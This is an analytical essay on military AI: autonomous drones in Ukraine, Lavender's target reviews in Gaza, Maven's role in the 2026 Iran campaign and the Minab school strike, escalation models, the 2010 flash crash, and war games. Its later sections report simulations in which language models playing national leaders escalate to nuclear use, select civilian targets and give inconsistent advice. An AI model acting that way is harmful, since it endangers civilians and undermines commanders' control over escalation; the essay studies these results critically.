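In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that small attack drones succeed 10 to 20 per cent of the time under manual control and about 70 to 80 per cent of the time with autonomous guidance. At those rates, a hit takes an average of five to ten drones under manual control and fewer than two with autonomous guidance. Part of the difference may arise because pilots save the autonomously guided drones for easier targets.

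Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, was less optimistic, telling Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. He gave no test data, but a developer has little reason to understate the technology's abilities. His figure need not contradict Bondar's, because it seems to measure how many targets the software can pick out, while hers measures success once a drone has a target. If both are right, software that handled both steps would hit fewer than four targets in ten (0.5 × 0.75).

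The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said they never automate the final strike step. They presumably meant the decision to attack, since terminal guidance automates the flight after that decision. Kahn and colleagues note in their study of West Point cadets that Ukraine also uses decision-support software, such as Delta and Kropyva, to combine sensor data and recommend actions. Some of the time saved in Ukraine may therefore be saved before a pilot marks a target.

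### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also sends small interceptor drones against the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. A pilot uses radar data to fly the interceptor towards the attack drone, then finds the target with the interceptor's camera. In the more automated versions, software steers the final approach, as it does in ground attacks.

These attackers are slow, so defenders have plenty of time to decide how to respond to a single one. Suppose radar detects a drone 20 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, and the interceptor averages 80 metres per second. If the defenders want to intercept it 5 kilometres away and need 10 seconds to form a track, the earlier formula gives a decision window of nearly four minutes. A pilot could use some of that time to check that the object isn't a friendly drone.

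But if each interception occupies a pilot for three minutes, forty attackers arriving together require about forty pilots. Automation helps here more by saving labour than by saving time, since one person might approve many interceptions that software then carries out. A mistake in the air is also less likely to kill someone than a mistake on the ground, although falling wreckage is still a danger and the software could destroy friendly drones, which rarely carry IFF equipment.

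### The 20-second review in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that helps identify suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the software marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the software marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army checked a sample and found about 10 per cent of the labels wrong.

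The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

In a footnote citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, Kahn and colleagues also call the account of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. The footnote gives no alternative review time and relies on one newspaper's reporting, while the 20-second figure relies on an officer's recollection. Both accounts could be partly right if a quick check at one stage came before or after a longer check at another, but no independent body has published measurements of review times.

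What a reviewer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex removes the 10 women and approves the 90 wrongly marked men, whether the check takes twenty seconds or twenty minutes. To notice that a marked man merely shares a fighter's name, the reviewer would need different evidence, such as a recording of his voice.

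The dispute over seconds also does not settle who was responsible. Commanders decide in advance, without the time pressure of an incoming missile, what confidence score to accept. If they accept a lower one, the list becomes longer and more of the names on it are likely to be wrong.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American targeting software was Maven, which had grown much larger since it searched drone footage in 2017. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed routes and munitions. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that Anthropic's language model Claude let people use Maven in ordinary language.

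American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives more than 13,000 after 38 days. These totals average about 430 and 340 targets a day. Both averages are consistent with a CSIS estimate, cited by Newsmax, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

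Claims about how much time Maven saved vary more. Some appear in articles from two Indian outlets, Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg report on an unreleased Pentagon investigation, and NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026).

| Claimed change | Who reports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some processes cut from hours or days to seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, cited by The Washington Institute | Asserted |
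| Much of the work on target lists cut from hours to minutes | People familiar with the Pentagon's review, cited by Zee News | Asserted |
| Time from finding to striking a target cut from as much as 72 hours to a few hours | NDTV | Asserted, with no source |
| Targeting 100 times faster with 20 people, before 2026 | Kahn and colleagues, citing earlier research | Estimated |

The claims concern different steps, so they can't all describe the same gain. The last one is also ambiguous because it compares the 20 people with a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000, a factor of 100. Some of the claimed speed may therefore be a saving in staff rather than time.

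None of these figures measures how long a person examined a target. Attacking a thousand targets in a day means one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because planners work in parallel and prepared much of the list before the war. If 50 people each spent ten hours reviewing those 1,000 targets, each target would get half an hour, compared with three minutes if only five people did the work.

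In O'Connor's article, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment research institute, calls the time available to review intelligence "exceedingly small" but gives no number. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Cooper said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. In these statements, neither Feldstein nor Cooper said what the reviewers checked.

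Their checks mattered because Maven often misidentified objects. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data that Military Times cites from Bloomberg. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software may have improved by 2026, and the figures don't show how the analysts did in bad weather. They do suggest that Maven was useful because it could search so many images, with people correcting many of its labels.

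### Maven before the war with Iran

Evidence on whether Maven led to more or fewer mistaken strikes includes the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed near the compound in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim.

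If the survivor is right, the software detected a real vehicle and people misjudged who was in it. More sensitive detection can lead to more such judgments, because a vehicle has to be noticed before anyone can decide to attack it. In other cases, the added sensitivity would reveal a real attacker.

Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased afterward, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The increase doesn't show that Maven caused it, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the quality of casualty reporting could also have changed over the same period. The number of strikes that used the software in Iraq and Syria is classified, so researchers can't compare them with strikes that didn't use it.

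Even the Pentagon may be unable to make this comparison. In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify them, according to Airwars. But *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the department, when pressed about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, answered that it was impossible to determine whether AI had played a part. One of the dead was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* (Marijan) calls him the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

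### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Counts of the dead range from about 156 to 175, including some 120 children. Nine months later, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so the account of them below relies on unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

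The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as military. But satellite images showed separate entrances added between mid-2015 and early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New Indian Express reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

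The officials identified several further failures:

- The order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets.
- The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.
- Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do here.

Palantir, the company behind Maven, replied that the data in the system, and the job of finding faults in the intelligence, were not its responsibility. It also said nothing showed that its software had caused the error. After the strike, Palantir built a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tool said it had already found some anomalies, Zee News reports.

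Semafor's earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited sources in March who said that people had caused the error. The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. No public evidence indicates that software chose the school independently of the faulty record. If the officials are right, staff relied on a check that the software did not provide and took the lack of a warning as reassurance. The aircraft identification experiment could not test this form of automation bias.

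Extra time would have helped only if someone had the task of looking outside the targeting database and the authority to remove the target. The database was wrong, so a reviewer who had nothing else to check would have approved the same target even with an extra hour. Looking at recent images or searching for the school's name might have revealed the mistake in a few minutes. Linking the analyst's note to the database might have prevented the strike without any extra time.

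Similar mistakes happened before AI had much to do with targeting. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up the same error.

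Faster targeting does not by itself raise the share of wrong targets. If one record in 1,000 is out of date and nobody notices, striking 13,000 targets means about 13 mistakes, whether the campaign takes a month or a year. But a slower campaign leaves more time to learn from the first mistake. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If planners took six hours to recognise such an error and warn their colleagues, a campaign striking about 40 targets an hour would hit about 250 more.

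A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. This conclusion concerns the people who planned and ordered the strike, regardless of what Maven contributed.

### Who sets the deadline

The planners of the Minab strike were under time pressure because their own government had ordered a massive first day of strikes. Surprise was valuable against leaders and mobile launchers, but the planners could have struck those first and checked doubtful buildings later, though the Iranians might have moved some equipment in the meantime.

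Cooper told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted by July, according to an Axios account that O'Connor cites. Delaying strikes on a few hundred uncertain sites for a week would therefore have held up only a small part of the campaign. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with progress towards victory. If he is right, the planners gave up time for checking and gained little in return.

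When a weapon is incoming, the attacker largely determines how long defenders have to respond, as when the crew of USS Gettysburg feared cruise missiles. On 1 March an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. They had sheltered in bunkers that morning until a loudspeaker announced an all-clear at about 9.38. The drone struck about 20 minutes later. No radar had detected it and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

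CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* places the post about 65 miles (105 kilometres) from Iran. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres per second would need 35 minutes to cover that distance. If this one flew straight from Iran at that speed, it was already in the air and about 60 kilometres away when the soldiers heard the all-clear. A drone that slow would have left the defenders minutes to decide how to respond, but without a usable warning they had no time to decide. Faster software for choosing a response could not have helped them, but another sensor might have.

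Automation can also give people more time in defence. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to 2 or 3 seconds, according to The Washington Institute. This too is a commander's claim, but if it is accurate, a pilot learns of a missile battery early enough to choose another route, and the software takes no part in deciding to fire. A false warning would spread just as quickly, but a needless detour usually does much less harm than a needless shot.

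### The September hearing and the Pentagon's answer

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress heard witnesses on military AI. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn called for tests that include realistic time pressure and show whether operators can interrupt a system. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International said that faster targeting makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike, Military Times reports.

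Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He would ask instead whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He warned that statistical systems can react erratically to small changes in their inputs. His questions apply equally to Maven and to a weapon that fires by itself.

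The commission opened with a story that favours human judgment. In 2004 the squad leader Nick Ellison saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the man's face, which an analyst reviewing overhead images cannot, so the story supports looking more closely at least as much as it supports having a person decide.

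Feldstein cautioned against blaming AI for every problem. AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which the record of the Minab school needed. He asked how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. That would help, but a fair comparison of strikes made with and without AI would also require the number of each that harmed no civilians.

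The Pentagon usually answers such criticism by saying that people make the final decisions. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". NDTV reports that Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, defended the tools in similar words. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed in the war.

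This answers who decides, but most of the witnesses were asking whether that person has the time and information to refuse. Both sides could be right about Minab, where a person may have approved the strike without being able to see the 2019 note. Determining whether reviewers of other strikes could have refused would require records of what they saw, how long they looked and how often they rejected a target. The Pentagon has been losing some of its capacity to investigate this. In May its inspector general found that the civilian-harm programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee no longer met.

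## Models and war games of automated forces facing each other

When Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, no automatic weapon fired back. In the closest thing to an exchange of fire, an F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his jet, as Scharre recounts in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The fighting ended there because the pilot and the battery were on the same side. Between two hostile forces with automated weapons, a single misread sensor might start a battle that neither government ordered. No known war has begun this way, so the case for taking the danger seriously rests on theory, a stock-market crash and simulations.

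### How a misreading could spread

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a severe political crisis in which two countries keep swarms of armed drones close to each other. At that range, the control software would have to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, by evading or by firing before its side's drones were destroyed. A glint of sunlight that looked like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could set off the shooting. The two sides could not rehearse the encounter, so nobody would know how their programs would interact. Altmann and Sauer accept that this mechanism would not operate against an opponent without automated forces.

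Scharre is more concerned with how long an error lasts. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person corrects it, which depends on how dangerous its task is, how fast it works and how long the correction takes. A person who approves every shot can stop after the first mistake, but a weapon acting alone could repeat it until it ran out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software might do the same. An opponent adds to the danger because each side hides its software from the other, which makes the weapons' reactions hard to predict. If one side does learn to predict how the other's weapons react, it can provoke them deliberately.

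Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a slower path to nuclear escalation, through government decisions. Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war before they have time to think may prepare their nuclear forces to launch on warning, before an enemy strike lands, and may also authorise local commanders in advance to launch. Fewer people could then stop a false alarm from leading to a nuclear attack, even if no machine fired by itself. Horowitz expects such risks mainly from countries that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. In remarks summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, he pointed out that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

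Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Militaries want weapons that work, so they test them, and leaders dislike arrangements that take away their control over escalation. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give a president more time to think. He considers the evidence on AI and nuclear stability too limited to support even a weak empirical claim.

His reasons for doubt are more convincing for nuclear weapons than for cheap drones, whose loss a commander can accept and which he or she may be more willing to let software control. Competition could also make a government less cautious. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that his country would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions. He added that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

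### A model of action and response

These arguments combine two things that a simple model can separate, namely how strongly each side responds and how quickly. Suppose each side answers the other's last action with one of its own, multiplied by a fixed factor r. The "size" of an action might be the number of missiles or drones it involves. If the exchange starts with a false detection of size 1, then

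size of the nth response = rⁿ

| Factor | Size of the tenth response | Total of all ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 170 |

The exchange grows if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, although the responses in an exchange that dies out can still add up to several times the original error.

None of these figures depends on speed. If leaders need five minutes to learn of the exchange and order a halt, and each response takes ten minutes, their order arrives before the first reply. If each response takes one second and the factor is 1.2, ten responses are over within ten seconds, and after 26 seconds a single response is more than a hundred times the size of the false detection. The factor still drives the escalation, but leaders no longer have time to lower it.

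Whether an exchange grows or dies out depends on the product of the two sides' response factors, which need not be equal. If one side answers with 1.5 times the fire it received and the other with 0.6 times, the product is 0.9 and the exchange dies out. One cautious side can therefore end an escalation without the other's agreement. But it has to fire back less than it received each time, which few commanders would accept if they believed the attack was real.

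The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Real forces run out of ammunition, which stops the growth but may leave both sides destroyed or defenceless.
- A commander who fears losing the whole force may launch everything at once, so the first response could be the largest.
- The factor and the speed may be connected. Software that fires after one reading has less evidence than software that waits for nine, so faster forces would probably start more exchanges by mistake.
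- A gun such as Phalanx fires at incoming missiles and not at the ship that launched them. If it shoots at a glint of sunlight, the opponent usually has nothing to answer, and the factor is close to zero.

Automatic defences like those already on warships are therefore much less likely to set off a spiral of escalation than weapons that attack the other side's launchers, ships or drones.

Altmann and Sauer give a civilian example of a slow spiral. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon used pricing programs that reacted to each other, and the price of an out-of-print biology textbook rose to $23.7 million without a sale. If the programs had together raised the price by 25% each round, a $100 book would have passed that price after 56 rounds. The rise took weeks, so the sellers had plenty of time to stop it, but they could not do so until one of them checked the price.

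### The stock-market crash of May 2010

Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, uses the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, as a more serious warning. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that September.

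At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then began to sell heavily themselves. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

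There were soon too few other buyers, and the fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded about 27,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The E-Mini's price fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to passages of the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

The selling rule can be treated as a response with its own factor. If each contract the program sells changes hands k times in the next minute, the program then sells 0.09 × k more contracts, and this number is the factor. When k is 5, the factor is 0.45 and the effect of each sale soon fades. When k is 12 or more, the factor exceeds 1, so each sale leads to more than one further sale and the selling grows. A rule that took account of price or time could have prevented this.

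At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group has an interest in praising its safeguard, but slides that the CFTC and SEC (2010) prepared for a joint meeting that May also place the start of the rebound at the pause.

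FOW reports that the original selling program kept selling until 2.51, while the market was rising. The pause therefore worked without stopping the program that had started the fall. It interrupted the loop between the other traders and gave buyers time to return. Most people can't work out what has gone wrong in a market in five seconds, so programs may have placed many of the new orders.

Scharre notes that outside researchers have disputed the official account, and that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with using such programs to manipulate the market. The head of enforcement at one of the regulators said the trader was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. If that is right, the crash happened partly because someone exploited how other people's software reacts, which an enemy would also try to do.

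### Why nobody can pause a war

The crash shows that fast programs can interact in ways their owners did not intend, and that a very short stop can be enough to break the loop. It is weaker evidence about how a battle would develop. Falling prices attract buyers, who tend to stop the fall, but the sinking of a ship does not bring in anyone with an interest in calming the fighting. Exchanges can also cancel clearly mistaken trades, while a missile strike cannot be undone.

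The most important difference is that all E-Mini trading passed through one exchange, which could stop everyone at once, while opposing forces share no such body. Scharre writes that war has no arbiter to call "time out", and Altmann and Sauer likewise point out that there is no authority above states. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't switch off anyone's weapons. A force that paused alone for five seconds would stop defending itself while the other side's missiles kept coming. The minimum delay that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes is also five seconds, but it would slow only the side that obeyed it.

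Markets can also tolerate needless pauses. After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges agreed to limit how far the price of a single share could move before trading in it stopped. Scharre reports that such safeguards tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Needless pauses in a market cost some money, but in combat a single pause at the wrong moment could lead to the loss of a ship.

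According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke. In a military crisis, both sides would be trying to find out whether something important, such as an attack, had really happened, and that would usually take longer than five seconds.

### Firing limits, distance and hotlines

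A country can program firing limits into its own weapons without anyone else's agreement, but their effect depends heavily on the kind of limit. In the model, a rule that no response may exceed size 1 prevents growth but lets two forces with a factor of 1.2 keep exchanging blows of that size indefinitely. A limit on the total ends the exchange. If a battery may fire only four missiles before a person has to authorise more, a false alarm can lead to the loss of at most four missiles and whatever they hit.

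The same limit would leave the battery helpless if eight real missiles arrived together. Commanders could reduce this danger by exempting shots at incoming missiles and limiting only attacks on launchers, ships and aircraft. But shots at an airliner misclassified as a missile would also be exempt, as they would be under the five-second proposal.

Agreements between countries on such limits would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that inspectors under a Cold War treaty could measure neutrons from a missile's warheads to tell whether it was banned or a permitted type that looked the same. No comparable measurement reveals how an AI system will behave. Altmann and Sauer add that a country could change its software back within minutes of an inspection. They also doubt that states with autonomous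 weapons would accept limits on how their swarms meet, because doing so would mean giving up too much military capability.

Altmann and Sauer would instead ban autonomous weapons and have every weapon keep secure records of its sensor data and its operators' commands. A state suspected of cheating would hand these over, encrypted, to an international body. The records might discourage cheating and could show after a clash which side's software had misread what, but they could not stop the clash itself.

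Distance is easier to check, because radar shows where a ship or a drone is. Distance also gives each side more time to react. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1 kilometre in about 3 seconds and 20 kilometres in about 67. In that extra minute, the software can take more readings, and a commander does not have to fire first to save the force. Two fleets can keep 20 kilometres apart on the open ocean, but not always in a strait, and armies on a front line can't do it.

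Rules for such encounters would matter most in the Pacific, where the United States and China both plan large fleets of uncrewed craft. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about these encounters. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the center's report recommends that the United States lead the writing of rules to help these craft avoid collisions. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for countries to share information about the machine-learning systems they deploy. Either arrangement could make a misreading less likely, but would not help once fighting had started.

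Hotlines suit slower crises than an exchange of ten responses in ten seconds, which would be over before anyone could use one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Altmann and Sauer count it among the safeguards that worked because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

Scharre doubts that a hotline would have resolved even the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The Soviets could have called the Pentagon, but a government that had launched missiles would have denied it, so a denial would have been weak evidence. This argument is strong for a surprise attack but weaker for the minutes after an automated clash, when a government can back up its denial by holding fire, which the other side can observe. A hotline might therefore help prevent a second exchange even if it is useless during the first.

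A stop signal sent directly between the two sides' computers would be fast enough, but no military would be likely to obey it automatically, because a country planning an attack could use it to switch off its victim's defences.

### War games with human players

The American research institute RAND ran a war game with AI and autonomous systems and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The study concerned conventional crises and conflicts. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they used these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

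The choice of settings suggests a danger that the model above does not capture. A government that hands control to its software to look determined gives up some of its chance to correct a mistake when tension is highest. The opponent may also fail to understand the message. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at recognising signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, although switching to uncrewed forces need not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

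RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. A single game can show how an escalation might happen, but not how often. A war game's designers also largely decide how its machines behave, so a result in which fast machines cause accidents depends partly on what the designers assumed about such machines.

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) had to make this kind of assumption openly in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial board game, changing its rules and engagement statistics so that companies of American and opposing troops could fight with remotely operated or fully autonomous vehicles. Their experiment, also for RAND, examined how well such vehicles might fight, not whether governments would lose control of a crisis.

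A more cautious player does not always produce a safer result. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares an AI-led American team with a human-led one in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The human-led team acted aggressively early on, sending escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and telling China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down. The AI-led team was more cautious, and China invaded Taiwan.

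The institute attributes the different endings to the teams' behaviour, but a single comparison can't rule out chance or a change of mind among the people playing China. The comparison does show why restraint is hard to evaluate. A military that always responds with less force than was used against it will end a spiral that began with a false alarm, but doing so may also encourage an opponent who intends to attack.

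People also misread each other when no machines are involved. The US Department of Defense (2014) describes a simulation in which China moved its DF-31 ballistic missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. The American side took this as a deliberate signal of resolve and sent its own missile submarines out of port. When China later moved submarines as a real signal, the Americans missed it because they received no intelligence about the move. Slower decisions would not have corrected either error without better information.

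### Language models as national leaders

Games with human players are expensive to repeat, but language models are cheap enough that researchers can run the same crisis many times with a model in the role of each government. These experiments test how models reason about conflicts described to them in words.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for these studies by testing five models that are now well out of date: GPT-4, an earlier version of GPT-4 without safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each game, one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The games began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each combination of model and opening ten times. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more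 common than violent ones, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear attack. The version of GPT-4 without safety training escalated most.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked how much of this behaviour a user could prevent. They repeated the neutral game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and varied the instructions and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Scores for actions ranged from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

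| Change to the game | Average escalation score per country |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | about 5.9 |
| Instruction to write down a plan that balances aims and risks | 4.61 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Instruction to write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 |

Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about de-escalation cut the average score by 57 per cent and reduced nuclear actions from about six in ten games to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

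Their results show that these tendencies are not fixed, but are weaker evidence that a model with the right instructions would be safe. Ten games without a nuclear attack are compatible with a true rate of about one game in four. All versions of the game also escalated to some extent over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the score does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a government that gave in to every demand would do very well on it. If 50 words can make a model more peaceful, a similarly short instruction could probably make it more aggressive.

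Newer models still escalate conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In about 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to give way, and they responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying.

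Payne's most relevant finding on time pressure is that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a fixed end. The deadline limited the number of turns, and the model could take as long as it needed to compose each answer. It seems to have responded to the prospect of losing when the game ended, much as commanders may fire because they expect to lose their weapons if they wait.

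Models may also tolerate more civilian harm as a crisis goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations set in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models selected some civilian targets, which the law of armed conflict forbids. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. A measure of how much civilian harm the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. An evaluation with only one question about a crisis would not detect that change.

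### Different answers to the same question

A commander who relies on a model's advice needs to know whether rewording the question would change the answer. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for open-ended advice and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness added by temperature did.

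A model that changes its answer when only the wording changes is erratic in the strict sense, because the new wording adds no information about the crisis. Lowering the temperature does not fix this. At a temperature near zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time to one wording but may reliably give a different answer to another. Someone who tested only one wording would wrongly conclude that the model is consistent.

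In another experiment, Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios at a temperature of zero. Elbaum and Panter report that the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. This is harder to call erratic, because a country's name carries information about its forces and past behaviour. The models also differed greatly from one another, so a government that replaced one with another might unintentionally change the crisis advice it receives.

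### Why text games reveal little about weapon controllers

Software that fires a weapon works from noisy sensor readings that arrive many times per second, unlike a language model in a crisis game. In Elbaum and Panter's game, the players read an orderly summary of events, and nothing happened in the game while they composed an answer. They took about 32 actions per country in 14 simulated days, roughly two a day.

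The text also establishes whether an attack is real, which is the question that matters most to an air-defence crew. Altmann and Sauer's scenario begins with sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, but such a mistake can occur in a text game only if the organisers write it into the story. These games therefore test how a model responds to a known attack, but not how a controller would respond to a doubtful one.

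At best, these models and war games provide evidence about the response factor. A total score per day is too crude even for that, because it does not show which action was a response to which. Researchers could estimate the factor better by running pairs of games that are identical except for one false report, and measuring how much each response exceeds the action before it. The results would be most useful for planning software that advises commanders over hours, such as Maven with Claude.

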